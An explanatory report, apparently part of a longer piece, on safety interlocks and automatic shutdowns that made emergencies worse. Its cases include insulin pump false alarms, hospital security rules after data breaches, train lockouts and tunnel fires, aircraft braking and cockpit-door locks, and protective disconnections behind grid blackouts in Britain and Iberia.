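The largest injury count comes from the Tandem Mobi, an insulin pump worn on the body. The pump can falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem Diabetes had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), an article on the FDA's announcement. Tandem is removing some of the pumps from use and has issued new instructions for the rest.

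The FDA classes an injury as serious if it needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage, so the count doesn't mean that 1,248 people were left with lasting harm. The article also doesn't give the number of pumps involved, so readers can't calculate a rate or compare it with Baxter's.

Losing insulin is less urgent than losing a vasopressor, since blood sugar usually takes hours to reach a dangerous level. But the extra time only helps if someone responds to the alarm. A hospital pump sounds its alarm near a nurse, whereas the wearer of an insulin pump may be asleep or a child at school. Insulin pump users also typically have no long-acting insulin in their bodies to fall back on.

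An earlier fault in the same pump involved the small motor that vibrates to alert the wearer. The Mobi's software regularly checks the current through this motor. If the current is out of range, the pump is designed to stop delivering insulin and become unusable, even though it also has an audible alarm. In October 2025 Tandem told customers that the software could register a motor failure when the motor was fine. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* lists four serious injuries and no deaths.

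Stopping insulin delivery at once because of a possible fault in the vibration motor seems hard to justify. The motor plays no part in delivering insulin, and the pump also has a sound alarm. There is a reason to check the motor, since a pump that can't alert its wearer could later become blocked without the wearer knowing. But the pump could have kept delivering insulin while it warned the wearer to arrange a replacement.

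Another Tandem pump, the t:slim X2, had a related problem: a speaker fault could stop insulin delivery and make the pump inoperative. HCAM's *FDA Alert*, a notice to care homes, lists 59 reported injuries and no deaths. Here the speaker fault could be real, but the pump stopped a treatment that didn't depend on the speaker.

### Hospitals after data breaches

After a data breach, a hospital may require longer passwords, add login steps or log out idle computers sooner. These measures block intruders more reliably, but they also slow down doctors and other staff who need a patient's record.

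Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) examined whether heart-attack care got worse at American hospitals after data breaches. Their data covered 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016, of which 311 had suffered a breach, according to HIPAA Journal's *Report Suggests Augmented Security Following a Data Breach Contributes to Increase*. They measured how long patients waited for an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart tracing doctors use to diagnose a heart attack, and how many heart-attack patients died within 30 days.

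Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in death rates instead of the rates themselves. Suppose the death rate falls by 0.80 percentage points at hospitals without a breach and by 0.44 at hospitals with one. The estimated effect of the breach is the gap of 0.36 points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved equally.

In the three years after a breach, the wait for an ECG rose by as much as 2.7 minutes, a substantial delay given that guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival. Deaths rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points, or 36 more for every 10,000 heart attacks. *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), an earlier version of the study, put average 30-day mortality at 14.16% in 2015. Relative to that figure, a rise of 0.36 percentage points is an increase of about 2.5%.

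The researchers blamed the hospitals' response to the breach more than the breach itself. One persuasive reason is that only 23 of the 264 breaches in the earlier version involved hacking or a similar computer incident. Most of the others involved lost or stolen data, or people viewing records without permission. The theft of a laptop doesn't slow down an emergency department, but login rules added afterward might. Dark Reading's *Fixing Hacks Has Deadly Impact on Hospitals* (2018) reports that Choi also found that the type and size of the breach made no difference to patients' outcomes.

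Their argument from timing is weaker. Johnson said that delays and deaths kept rising for about three years, as he would expect if hospitals introduced security changes gradually (Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019)). But Choi and Johnson explain that Medicare publishes the death rate as a 36-month average. If a hospital's true death rate jumped overnight and stayed high, the published rate would still take three years to show the full increase. The slow rise in deaths therefore suggests a lasting problem, but it doesn't show that the problem developed gradually or that security changes caused it.

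A breach could also cause lasting problems through investigations, fines and repairs, which Choi and Johnson mention can divert money and attention from patient care. They put the average cost of a typical breach affecting 500 patients at about $200,000. A hospital that is careless with data may also be careless with patients. The method removes any such difference that stays constant over time, but it can't remove a decline in management that began around the time of the breach and contributed to both the breach and worse care.

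The study's biggest gap is that it had no data on what each hospital changed. Nobody knows which of the 311 hospitals lengthened their passwords or shortened their logout times, and nobody has linked a delayed ECG to a login screen. Johnson acknowledged that the researchers could not identify the cause or say which measures might be responsible. The finding that care worsened after breaches is reasonably well supported. Security controls are a plausible explanation, but the study didn't test it. A fairly easy test would be to compare hospitals that adopted strict login rules after a breach with hospitals that responded in other ways.

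### The antivirus scan and the heart monitor

On 8 February 2016, a monitor went black during a heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. The monitor was part of Merge Hemo, a system that displays and records the patient's vital signs during the procedure. Staff took about five minutes to restart the application while the patient lay sedated, then completed the procedure successfully (HIPAA Journal, 2016).

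The hospital had set its antivirus software to scan the computer every hour, against the manufacturer's recommendation. IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* attributes this finding to an FDA investigation, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery* traces it to a report the manufacturer filed with the FDA. The manufacturer blamed the hospital for not following its installation instructions, which specified which files to scan and which to skip.

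News coverage of the incident tended to leave out another possible explanation. In April 2014, Merge had begun recalling several versions of the software because they could crash during a procedure on computers running Windows 7. RecallCheck's *Merge Hemo software*, a copy of the FDA record, lists version 9.40.1 among them, which the hospital was using in 2016, but doesn't give the cause of the crashes. The scan may have triggered a crash that the software was already prone to, or may just have been running when the software crashed.

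If the scan was responsible, the case is an example of a security check that suits an office computer but not a medical one. Antivirus software can delay access to a file while it checks the contents. An office worker may not notice a pause of a few seconds, but a program that displays a patient's heartbeat can't wait that long for its data.

Merge had another antivirus problem the same year, in its eye-imaging products. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017), an antivirus program could treat a newly captured image as an unwanted file and permanently delete it. This is a clear false stop, but staff can usually photograph the eye again.

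## When have automatic stops on trains and aircraft made an emergency worse?

Railways treat a stationary train as safe, so trains stop if a signal or brake fails. This usually only delays passengers, but it can endanger them if the train stops in a burning station or many kilometres inside a tunnel. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its safeguards block particular actions, such as using certain braking devices before landing or opening the cockpit door from outside.

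The deadliest cases are the Daegu subway fire of 2003 and the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which shut doors kept people from saving themselves or others. In both, people's decisions did at least as much harm as the equipment. The easiest case to learn from happened in Britain in 2019, when a plain design mistake delayed or cancelled hundreds of trains.

### Trains that drivers could not restart

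Britain's electricity supply alternates 50 times a second, or at 50 hertz. On the afternoon of Friday 9 August 2019, a power failure on the national grid made this frequency fall. It reached a low of 48.8 hertz, stayed below 49.0 for about 33 seconds, and was back at 50 within roughly four minutes, according to the *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road.

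Most electric trains kept running, but 29 trains built by Siemens and operated by Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR) shut down within 0.2 seconds of the frequency dropping below 49.0 Hz. Each train switched off the converter that feeds its motors from the overhead line. The batteries could run emergency lighting and fans, but they couldn't move the train. Two trains of another type got stuck behind the stopped trains.

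The drivers tried to restart the trains and failed. GTR's control staff then diagnosed the fault and radioed instructions for a "battery reset", which restarts the train's software. That worked on 7 trains. The other 22 needed a technician to connect a laptop. GTR sent 18 technicians at once and found more within the hour, but some of the trains were hard to reach. Staff evacuated passengers from 30 trains, some of them onto the track. Across the network, operators cancelled 371 trains and cut short another 220.

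The reported numbers vary. The regulator's own conclusion mentions 30 trains that needed a technician, not 22. RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset*, a magazine article based on GTR's report, reports 60 shutdowns, 27 of which staff resolved without a technician. On either full count, more than half the trains were stuck until a technician arrived with a laptop.

Seven of the trains had older software, which let drivers clear a lockout with a battery reset. Siemens had been replacing that software because it had found that the reset was dangerous. A train may lock out a system for many reasons, most of them harmless, and the same reset cleared them all. A driver who wanted to get moving could therefore unknowingly restore power to a damaged component and start a fire or electrocute someone. The Therac-25's resume key likewise let operators dismiss trivial and deadly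 faults with the same easy action.

In the new version, Siemens listed the conditions that a reset could make worse and made each one trigger a permanent lockout, which only a technician could clear after finding the cause. This was a reasonable response to the danger, but low supply frequency should not have been on the list.

A frequency dip comes from the power supply, not from a fault in the train. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the converter is switched off at the wrong frequency because it could produce electromagnetic interference and disturb signalling circuits. That danger ends when the frequency recovers, which leaves a technician nothing to look for. A dip also affects every train on the supply at once, whereas most of the faults on the list would affect one train at a time, and an operator with enough technicians for one broken train won't have enough for 22.

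The trains could have restarted themselves. Siemens told the regulator that in the original design the converter locked when the frequency fell below 49.0 hertz and restarted without the driver when it rose above 49.5. The half-hertz gap keeps the converter from switching on and off repeatedly if the frequency hovers around 49. With that design, the trains would have had power again about four minutes after the dip began. The regulator thought an automatic reset would probably have caused the least disruption without adding any risk.

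Siemens accepted that a temporary dip should not have caused a permanent lockout, and agreed to change the software. The regulator also asked Siemens to check every other condition on the list. That seems the more important request, because following the rules would not have caught this mistake. The European standard allows the supply frequency to fall to 47 hertz, but a note in the standard lets trains disconnect their motors below 49 hertz, and the regulator found no breach.

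The regulator mentioned no injuries and considered the disruption modest for a power failure over such a large area. As far as the report shows, nobody on those trains urgently needed to be somewhere else. If one of the trains had been on fire in a tunnel, a lockout that only a visiting technician could clear would have been more dangerous.

### The second train at Daegu

On 18 February 2003, a man set fire to a subway train with petrol as it pulled into Jungangno station in Daegu, South Korea. The fire killed 192 people. Many of them were on a second train, number 1080, which arrived on the opposite track about three and a half minutes after the fire began and stopped 1.3 metres from the burning one.

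*Daegu Subway Fire* (Stern, 2026), a short history, reports that the driver of train 1080 opened the doors, saw smoke pouring in and closed them again. Soon an automatic fire detection system cut the power to both trains, so train 1080 could not leave. The driver told passengers three times to stay seated while he asked the control centre what to do. When the controllers finally told him to get out, he took the master key with him, as the rules required. Removing the key disconnected the backup batteries from the doors. According to Stern, 171 of the 250 people aboard had already escaped, and the other 79 died.

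Two pieces of equipment therefore hindered the passengers, and the evidence for each is different. Hong's *The progress and controlling Situation of Daegu Subway Fire Disaster* confirms that the driver removed the key at about 10:02 and that passengers got out of the first and fourth cars, where someone had opened doors by hand. Many others could not open theirs. Lee and Hur's *A Detailed CFD Simulation of the 2003 Daegu Metro Station Fire* (2012) also reports that only a few doors were open, "due to power failure". Neither source mentions a detector cutting the power. The loss of power is well supported, but the claim that an automatic system caused it rests on Stern's account.

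The power cut mattered because the train could otherwise have left before the fire reached it. In Lee and Hur's timeline, the train arrived at 9:56:45 and the fire spread to it at 9:59:11. A driver who had power and pulled out immediately would probably have saved nearly everyone aboard. But this driver was waiting for instructions, and may well have waited through those two and a half minutes even with the power on.

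Power should be cut in a fire because a live overhead line can kill people on the track and firefighters with hoses. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Fire on HGV shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2007), a British report on a later fire, describes firefighters who had a hose ready but waited about an hour for staff to make the line safe. But at Daegu, the second train still needed power to get away. It would have been safer to delay the cut until any train that could leave had left.

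Tying the doors to the master key is harder to defend. Taking the key presumably prevents anyone else from driving an unattended train, but that doesn't require shutting people inside. Train doors can't simply unlock when the power fails, as a fire exit does, because passengers might fall from a moving train, so they need a handle that works without power. Train 1080 had one, but Stern writes that it was under a seat and poorly labelled, and passengers were looking for it in thick smoke.

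The staff's errors came earlier and were at least as serious. A fire alarm went off in the station at 9:53, more than two minutes before train 1080 left the previous station. Hong reports that staff ignored it because false alarms were common. Controllers then told the driver to enter the station with caution when they could have held him back. The driver closed the doors and kept people in their seats. If the staff had believed the alarm, train 1080 would not have entered the station, and neither the power cut nor the key would have affected it.

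Open doors would not have guaranteed the passengers' survival, because fifty people died in the station itself. Lee and Hur's computer simulation suggests that carbon monoxide took about 20 minutes to reach breathing height along the whole platform level, which would have left time to reach the stairs. But the simulation tracked heat and gas, and people who can't see the stairs may not find them. People also don't always leave when they can. In Hong's survey of survivors, fewer than 30% said they escaped as soon as they noticed the fire, while more said they waited or tried to contact someone outside.

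In May 2025 an arsonist tried something similar in Seoul. He poured petrol along a subway car in a tunnel under the Han River and lit it while 481 people were on the train. Moon (2025), in *Video shows Seoul subway arson had all the makings of catastrophe*, reports that flames filled the car within 20 seconds. Passengers pulled emergency brakes, opened the doors by hand and walked out along the track. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Fire-resistant subway interiors help avert tragedy*, add that passengers called the driver on an intercom and found the door levers beneath the seats. Hospitals treated 23 people for smoke inhalation and minor injuries, and nobody died.

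The door levers helped passengers in Seoul escape, but less flammable trains also gave them more time. South Korean subways had replaced the flammable seats, floors and walls of their trains after the Daegu fire. A fire official said that little burned in Seoul except rubbish and belongings, whereas at Daegu the trains themselves burned. With only two fires to compare, we can't separate these effects. Still, prosecutors thought even a few seconds' delay would probably have killed someone, which is a strong reason to let passengers open a door without asking anyone.

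### A warning light in the Channel Tunnel

Eurotunnel, the operator of the Channel Tunnel, originally planned for burning trains to keep moving. On 18 November 1996, security guards saw flames on a shuttle train as it entered the tunnel from France. The train carried lorries on open-sided wagons, with their drivers in a coach near the front. Under Eurotunnel's policy, the train was supposed to continue through the tunnel to an emergency siding in Britain, where firefighters could reach it in the open.

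The train travelled about 19 kilometres before stopping. About eight minutes after it entered the tunnel, a stop warning lit up on the driver's desk, indicating a fault that could derail the train. The driver made a controlled stop with the coach beside a door to the service tunnel, a separate passage with its own clean air supply. The overhead line then lost power, so the train could not have set off again.

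Fire damage to a control circuit for the props and bridging plates, which are part of the equipment for loading lorries, may well have triggered the warning. The safety authority later told Eurotunnel that its new procedures must allow for that circuit failing. If the fire did trigger the warning, the loading equipment was probably in place and the train was in danger from the fire but not of derailing.

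Stopping made the passengers' situation worse at first. The moving train had left most of its smoke behind, but once it stopped, the smoke moved forward and surrounded the coach. According to *Special report* (Alalouff, 2008), the safety authority estimated the fire's size at about 1.5 megawatts before the train entered the tunnel, 10 when it stopped and perhaps 50 soon afterwards.

After the train stopped, smoke hid the exit from the crew. Commercial Motor's minute-by-minute account, *The Fire* (1999), describes a driver trapped in his cab by smoke and a train manager who let more smoke in when he opened a coach door to look for the exit. Controllers had started the emergency fans with the blades set wrongly, so the fans had no effect. They corrected this at 22:20, 22 minutes after the stop, and the train manager could then see the way out. *Chunnel staff at fault over train fire* (Ramesh,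 1997) reports that 30 lorry drivers needed hospital treatment. One of them, quoted in the Minnesota Daily's *Blaze underscores risks tunnel beneath sea*, thought another five or ten minutes would have killed them all.

Ignoring the light would also have been risky. About 31 kilometres of tunnel remained, which would have taken nearly 19 minutes at the controllers' limit of 100 kilometres an hour, and the fire had grown almost sevenfold in the previous ten minutes. It could have disabled the brakes or a locomotive, and the train might then have stopped with the coach nowhere near a door.

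The overhead line failed within seconds of the stop, but the stop may have caused that failure. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch explains that the copper wire, which is under tension, breaks at around 300°C. A moving train spreads its heat along the wire, while a stationary one heats a single stretch. The loss of power therefore doesn't establish that the train had little time left, and it could perhaps have driven out if it had kept moving.

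The safety authority decided against driving a burning lorry shuttle through the tunnel, and Eurotunnel now stops the train and evacuates it. Later fires mostly support that choice. When another lorry caught fire in the tunnel in August 2006, the driver passed a zone where he was not supposed to stop, then halted at a door to the service tunnel. All 34 people were off the train within ten minutes, unhurt. In 2015, according to *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel*, 42 people got out in less than 15 minutes. After a fire in 2008, however, 14 lorry drivers went to hospital, some with smoke inhalation.

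The comparison suggests that the problem in 1996 was poor preparation for a stop, rather than the stop itself. Eurotunnel had planned for the train to keep moving, so when it stopped, the staff had to improvise with fans and doors that they had not learned to use properly. A month after the fire, Felix Schmid, a railway engineer at the University of Sheffield, argued in a letter in Times Higher Education, *Rail against expectations* (1996), that when a system stops for safety, people fall back on emergency equipment and written procedures, which are often less safe than the system that stopped. He wanted railways to "degrade gracefully" instead of stopping regardless of the situation.

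Passenger trains in the same tunnel still follow the old rule. They drive out if they can, the railway journalist Richard Hope writes in an article on fire protection for the shuttles. To make this possible, each train has two locomotives, either of which can pull it out alone, and its carriages can contain a fire for 30 minutes, the time needed to cross the 50-kilometre tunnel at 100 kilometres an hour. The lorry wagons can't contain a fire because enclosed ones would be too heavy for the track when fully loaded. In an earlier article, Hope put the cost of enclosing them at nearly £1 billion, mostly from business Eurotunnel would lose while it developed new wagons.

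Stopping also leaves a burning train in the tunnel, where it can do enormous damage. Eurotunnel has since built stopping places equipped to contain a fire. In 2015 the train lost power and stopped beyond the last of them. TunnelTalk's *Channel Tunnel fire investigation recommendations* (2016) reports that investigators' main recommendation was to make sure burning trains stop inside these places.

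### Emergency brake override

A passenger who pulls an alarm handle may also stop a train in a bad place. On older trains, the handle applied the brakes directly, even if the train was on a bridge or in a tunnel. Emergency brake override lets the driver postpone the stop.

When a passenger pulls the alarm handle, the driver gets an alarm showing where on the train it came from. The driver acknowledges it, talks to the passenger over an intercom and decides whether to stop at once or continue to somewhere safer. Railway News' *Europe's Smart Rail Alarms* gives the next station as a typical choice. The European standard, BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system system requirements for mainline rail*, requires the train to stop automatically if it is at a platform or if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm.

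Both exceptions make sense. At a platform, the passenger may have seen someone caught in a door, and the train is already in a good place to evacuate. A driver who doesn't respond may be ill, and nobody else on board can choose a better place to stop. The system still fails closed, but only after the driver, who can see the signals and knows the line, has had a chance to object.

The override works only if the train can still move, so it would not have helped at Daegu once the power was off. Tunnel planners therefore usually provide places to stop along the way. BBT, the company behind the Brenner Base Tunnel under the Alps, plans for a train in trouble to leave the tunnel if it can and otherwise to stop at an underground emergency station with fresh air and escape doors.

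### Braking devices at Warsaw

An aircraft's ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to cut lift and press the wheels onto the runway so that the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers help slow the aircraft by redirecting air from the engines forwards. Using either in the air can be catastrophic, so the Airbus A320 has an interlock that keeps both off until its sensors detect a landing.

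On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The pilots expected a strong crosswind and sudden changes in wind, so they came in fast and tilted the aircraft to the right. But the wind had shifted and was now largely behind them. The right wheels touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels touched down nine seconds later, after the aircraft had passed the halfway point.

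The thrust reversers needed a load of about six tonnes on each of the two main landing-gear legs. The spoilers needed either the same load or wheels turning at 72 knots. Neither condition was met, because only the right wheels were down and they were sliding on a film of water instead of spinning. For roughly 750 metres of runway, the pilots had neither device and could not override the interlock. The aircraft ran off the end, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

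The Polish investigators mainly blamed the pilots' decisions in the changing wind, and listed the braking design as a factor that limited what the pilots could do. This seems fair, because an aircraft that lands long and fast on a wet runway with a tailwind may overrun even if everything works. But this aircraft was still moving at about 72 knots when it left the runway, and nine more seconds of spoilers would surely have slowed it more.

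The interlock guards against a far worse danger. In 1970 a pilot on an Air Canada DC-8 deployed the spoilers by mistake about 60 feet above the runway at Toronto, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 109 people on board. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and the aircraft broke up, killing 223. An override that let pilots deploy these devices whenever they believed they had landed would have helped at Warsaw, but it would have made accidents like the one in Toronto possible again.

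Airbus kept the interlock but later reduced the load it required on each landing gear leg. An aircraft in flight has no weight on its wheels, so a limit of six tonnes was much stricter than needed to tell flying from landing. The lower limit allows the devices to work sooner after a light or uneven touchdown, with very little loss of protection.

### The cockpit door on Germanwings 9525

After hijackers got into the cockpits of four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that intruders could not break down. The crew still needed a way in if both pilots fell unconscious. On an A320, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit, and if nobody reacts, the door unlocks for a few seconds. A pilot inside can refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for several minutes.

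This cockpit door design fails open if nobody inside can respond but stays closed if someone inside objects, so it depends on that person being trustworthy. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, kept him out and set the autopilot to descend. For most of the next ten minutes, the captain and others asked to come in, knocked, and finally struck the door hard enough for the cockpit recorder to pick up the blows. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

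France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that Lubitz had crashed the aircraft deliberately. It also found that the door's resistance to forced entry had made it impossible to reach him in time. A similar crash had happened in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and flew into the ground in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board.

A code that always opened the door from outside could have let the captain in, but a hijacker could force a captain or flight attendant to reveal or use it. Someone must have final control of the door, and its designers gave that control to the person in the cockpit, who is much more likely to be a sane pilot than a hijacker.

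The death tolls are only weak evidence for this choice. Locked doors helped two pilots kill 183 people on these flights, while the attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000, but nobody can count the hijackings that the doors have prevented. Airport screening also changed after 2001, and passengers became more willing to fight back, so the absence of similar attacks can't be attributed to the doors alone. The BEA did not recommend changing the lock. It focused on pilots' mental health, including when doctors should break confidentiality and how to reduce pilots' fear of losing their income if they admit to being ill.

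Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant taking the place of any pilot who left. This kept the lock as strong as before but ensured that someone inside could open the door. In 2016 the regulator relaxed the advice and let airlines make their own assessments, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule the following year. Critics had argued that each swap gives a hijacker a better chance by keeping the door open longer, and that a flight attendant might not be able to stop a determined pilot.

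## What happens when grid equipment disconnects to protect itself?

Power lines, generators and large customers all have equipment that disconnects them from the grid when current, voltage or frequency goes outside set limits. One disconnection rarely matters, because other lines and generators can compensate. But if many disconnect within a few seconds, the remaining ones may not be able to. More than a million customers in Britain lost power this way in 2019, and a similar chain of disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in 2025.

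### Dependability and security

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line or machine. If the readings suggest a fault, such as a short circuit, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open, which engineers call a trip. Although the breaker opens, this is a way of failing closed because it stops the current.

Engineers judge relays by their dependability, which is how reliably they trip when there is a fault, and their security, which is how reliably they don't trip when there is none. A missed stop is a failure of dependability, and a false stop is a failure of security.

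As with other checks, reducing missed faults usually increases unnecessary trips, and vice versa. A fault at the far end of a long line may draw only slightly more current than ordinary customers do on a hot evening. If engineers set the relay to trip at a low current, it will catch the distant fault but may also cut off customers when demand is high. They can delay the trip so that brief disturbances pass without a disconnection, but a real fault then has longer to damage equipment.

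Adding a second relay reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a relay misses 1% of faults and trips wrongly in 1% of harmless disturbances, and that two relays make their mistakes independently. If either relay can trip the line, they miss only one fault in 10,000, but false trips nearly double, to about 2%. If both must agree, the two rates are reversed. With three relays and a majority vote, both kinds of error fall to about three in 10,000. A third relay costs more, though, and the vote doesn't help if all three have the same wrong setting.

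Grid engineers have traditionally favoured dependability. A missed fault can destroy a transformer or kill someone, but a line that trips for no reason usually inconveniences nobody because the power takes another route. This reasoning is sound as long as false trips happen one at a time.

### The British power failure of 9 August 2019

A grid's frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply. Britain's system operator, National Grid ESO, keeps power in reserve to stop such a fall. On the afternoon of 9 August 2019 it held enough to cover a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts (MW), the output of the largest single source then running.

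At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, as intended. *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator Ofgem, describes what happened next.

About 150 MW of small generators on local networks disconnected first. These generators have "loss of mains" protection, which shuts them down if their part of the network is cut off from the rest, because a generator that keeps feeding an isolated section could endanger anyone working on it. The protection cannot directly detect the break, so it relies on signs such as a sudden shift in the voltage wave or a rapid change in frequency. The lightning strike produced such a shift, although the generators were still connected to the national grid.

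Two large plants lost output almost immediately afterwards. At Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm, the voltage control system became unstable and output dropped from 799 MW to 62 MW. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government and industry, reports that the manufacturer had already written a software update that would have prevented this and planned to install it five days later. At Little Barford, a gas-fired power station, sensors gave conflicting readings of the steam turbine's speed, so the control system shut the turbine down, which removed another 244 MW. The committee could not find out why the readings differed.

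Within about a second, the grid had lost more than 1,130 MW. The frequency was falling faster than 0.125 hertz per second, and many older small generators had loss-of-mains protection set to trip at that rate. Another 350 to 430 MW disconnected, bringing the total to about 1,500 MW.

The reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 hertz after 25 seconds, and the frequency began to recover. But steam pressure was building in Little Barford's pipework, and about a minute after the lightning strike one of the station's two gas turbines shut down for safety, which cut 210 MW of supply. When the frequency fell to 49 hertz, more small generators tripped, for a net loss of about 200 MW.

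When the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, relays on the local networks automatically disconnected 892 MW of demand, cutting off 1.15 million customers. This was the first of nine stages of load shedding, a last resort that can disconnect up to 60% of demand to save the rest of the grid. The first stage worked, but less efficiently than planned, because about 550 MW of small generation also dropped out at this point, so the national grid had only about 350 MW less to supply. Staff at Little Barford then shut down the second gas turbine, which had been producing 187 MW, because they were worried about the steam pressure. The frequency was back at 50 hertz within five minutes, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

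Ofgem wrote that generators set to disconnect when grid frequency changed by 0.125 hertz per second had tripped "unnecessarily", while the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee wrote that their protection "worked as intended". Both are right, because the relays tripped at the rate they were set to, but that rate no longer suited a grid with so much small generation. Britain lost 1,300 to 1,500 MW from small generators that afternoon, possibly more than it lost from the two large plants.

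The disconnection of small generators may well have turned a close call into a blackout. Just before the load shedding, the grid was short of at least 1,990 MW. Hornsea and Little Barford accounted for about 1,190 MW of that, only slightly more than the reserve.

Some of the worst effects came from customers' own protection systems. Besides the trains that Siemens' software left stranded, two hospitals lost mains power because their internal safety systems disconnected them. Load shedding cut off two more. All four switched automatically to back-up power, and the reviews mention no harm to patients. An oil refinery's safety systems also shut the plant down when they detected the drop in frequency. The disturbance lasted five minutes, but the refinery took several weeks to return to full operation.

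Holding more reserve would make such a failure less likely, but it is expensive. The operator spent more than £270 million on reserve and frequency response in 2018/19, which customers paid for through their bills. Only one comparable loss of generation had occurred in the previous 25 years. Correcting the relay settings seems the better place to start, because each generator that stays connected reduces the reserve the grid needs. Britain began correcting them for generators above 5 megawatts in 2014, and started a programme for smaller ones in the year of the blackout.

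### Identical thresholds

Suppose a grid has 1,000 small generators, and each has a 1% chance of tripping wrongly in a disturbance. If the errors are independent, the grid will lose about ten generators and almost never more than 25. But frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so if all the generators have the same frequency limit, either none of them trips or all 1,000 do.

From the mid-2000s, German rules required solar panels on local networks to disconnect immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. High frequency means the grid has too much power, so disconnecting a few panels would help. The rule was reasonable when Germany had few panels, but within several years its panels could produce several times the 3,000 MW that continental Europe held in reserve. If the frequency had reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny day, the disconnections could have turned a small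 surplus into an enormous shortage within a fraction of a second.

Germany changed the rule before this could happen. New inverters, which convert a solar panel's output to the grid's alternating current, had to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. The government also made owners change the settings on several hundred thousand existing installations. If many generators each reduce their output slightly, they can correct a surplus without creating a shortage.

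California's solar inverters shared a different flaw. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath major power lines in the mountains east of Los Angeles and caused a series of short circuits. Protective equipment on the lines cleared them normally, but after the worst one the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power. Investigators found that more than half of the loss came from inverters that had misread the frequency. A short circuit briefly distorts the voltage wave, and the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from the distorted wave and disconnected immediately, although the grid's actual frequency stayed close to 60 hertz.

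Most of the remaining inverters stopped feeding power because they were set to do so when the voltage was low. To deal with the misreadings, manufacturers made the inverters wait before tripping on low frequency, so that a distortion lasting a few hundredths of a second would not trip them. A real drop in frequency would last long enough for the inverters to detect it.

### Rules for staying connected

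Grid rules once required small generators to disconnect at the first sign of trouble. This kept them from interfering with repairs and protection, and losing them had little effect on the grid. As their share of the supply grew, regulators began to require them to stay connected through disturbances. A "ride-through" rule specifies how far the voltage or frequency may stray from normal, and for how long, before a generator is allowed to disconnect.

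PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia, adopted voluntary guidelines for wind and solar in 2019. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, now has a ride-through standard for generators that use inverters.

*Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali and Davis, 2026) describes a proposed exception to NERC's standard that would exempt some generators connected through high-voltage direct-current lines from the limits on repeated voltage dips within ten seconds. During a dip, these lines can't deliver all of their power, and devices called choppers turn the excess into heat. Several dips in quick succession could overheat the choppers. Forcing the generators to stay connected anyway could destroy the equipment, and the grid would then be without it for much longer.

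### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators investigated and found that it was the first European blackout caused by a cascade of high voltage (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026).

Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators and coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

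At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation near Granada disconnected after a transformer tripped. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage. At 12:33:16, another 727 MW tripped near Badajoz, and a second later 928 MW tripped across five provinces. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption and raised the voltage further, which tripped more generators. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada trip.

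The generators had very little room between normal operation and disconnection. Spain sometimes allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run as high as 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. The panel also found that many protection settings either broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some small rooftop solar systems also appear to have disconnected, which would have raised the voltage further.

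Many wind and solar plants made the problem worse even before they disconnected. They absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, instead of responding to the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

Spain still had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had switched some off during earlier periods of low voltage, and someone had to reconnect them manually. The cascade was over before anyone could have done so.

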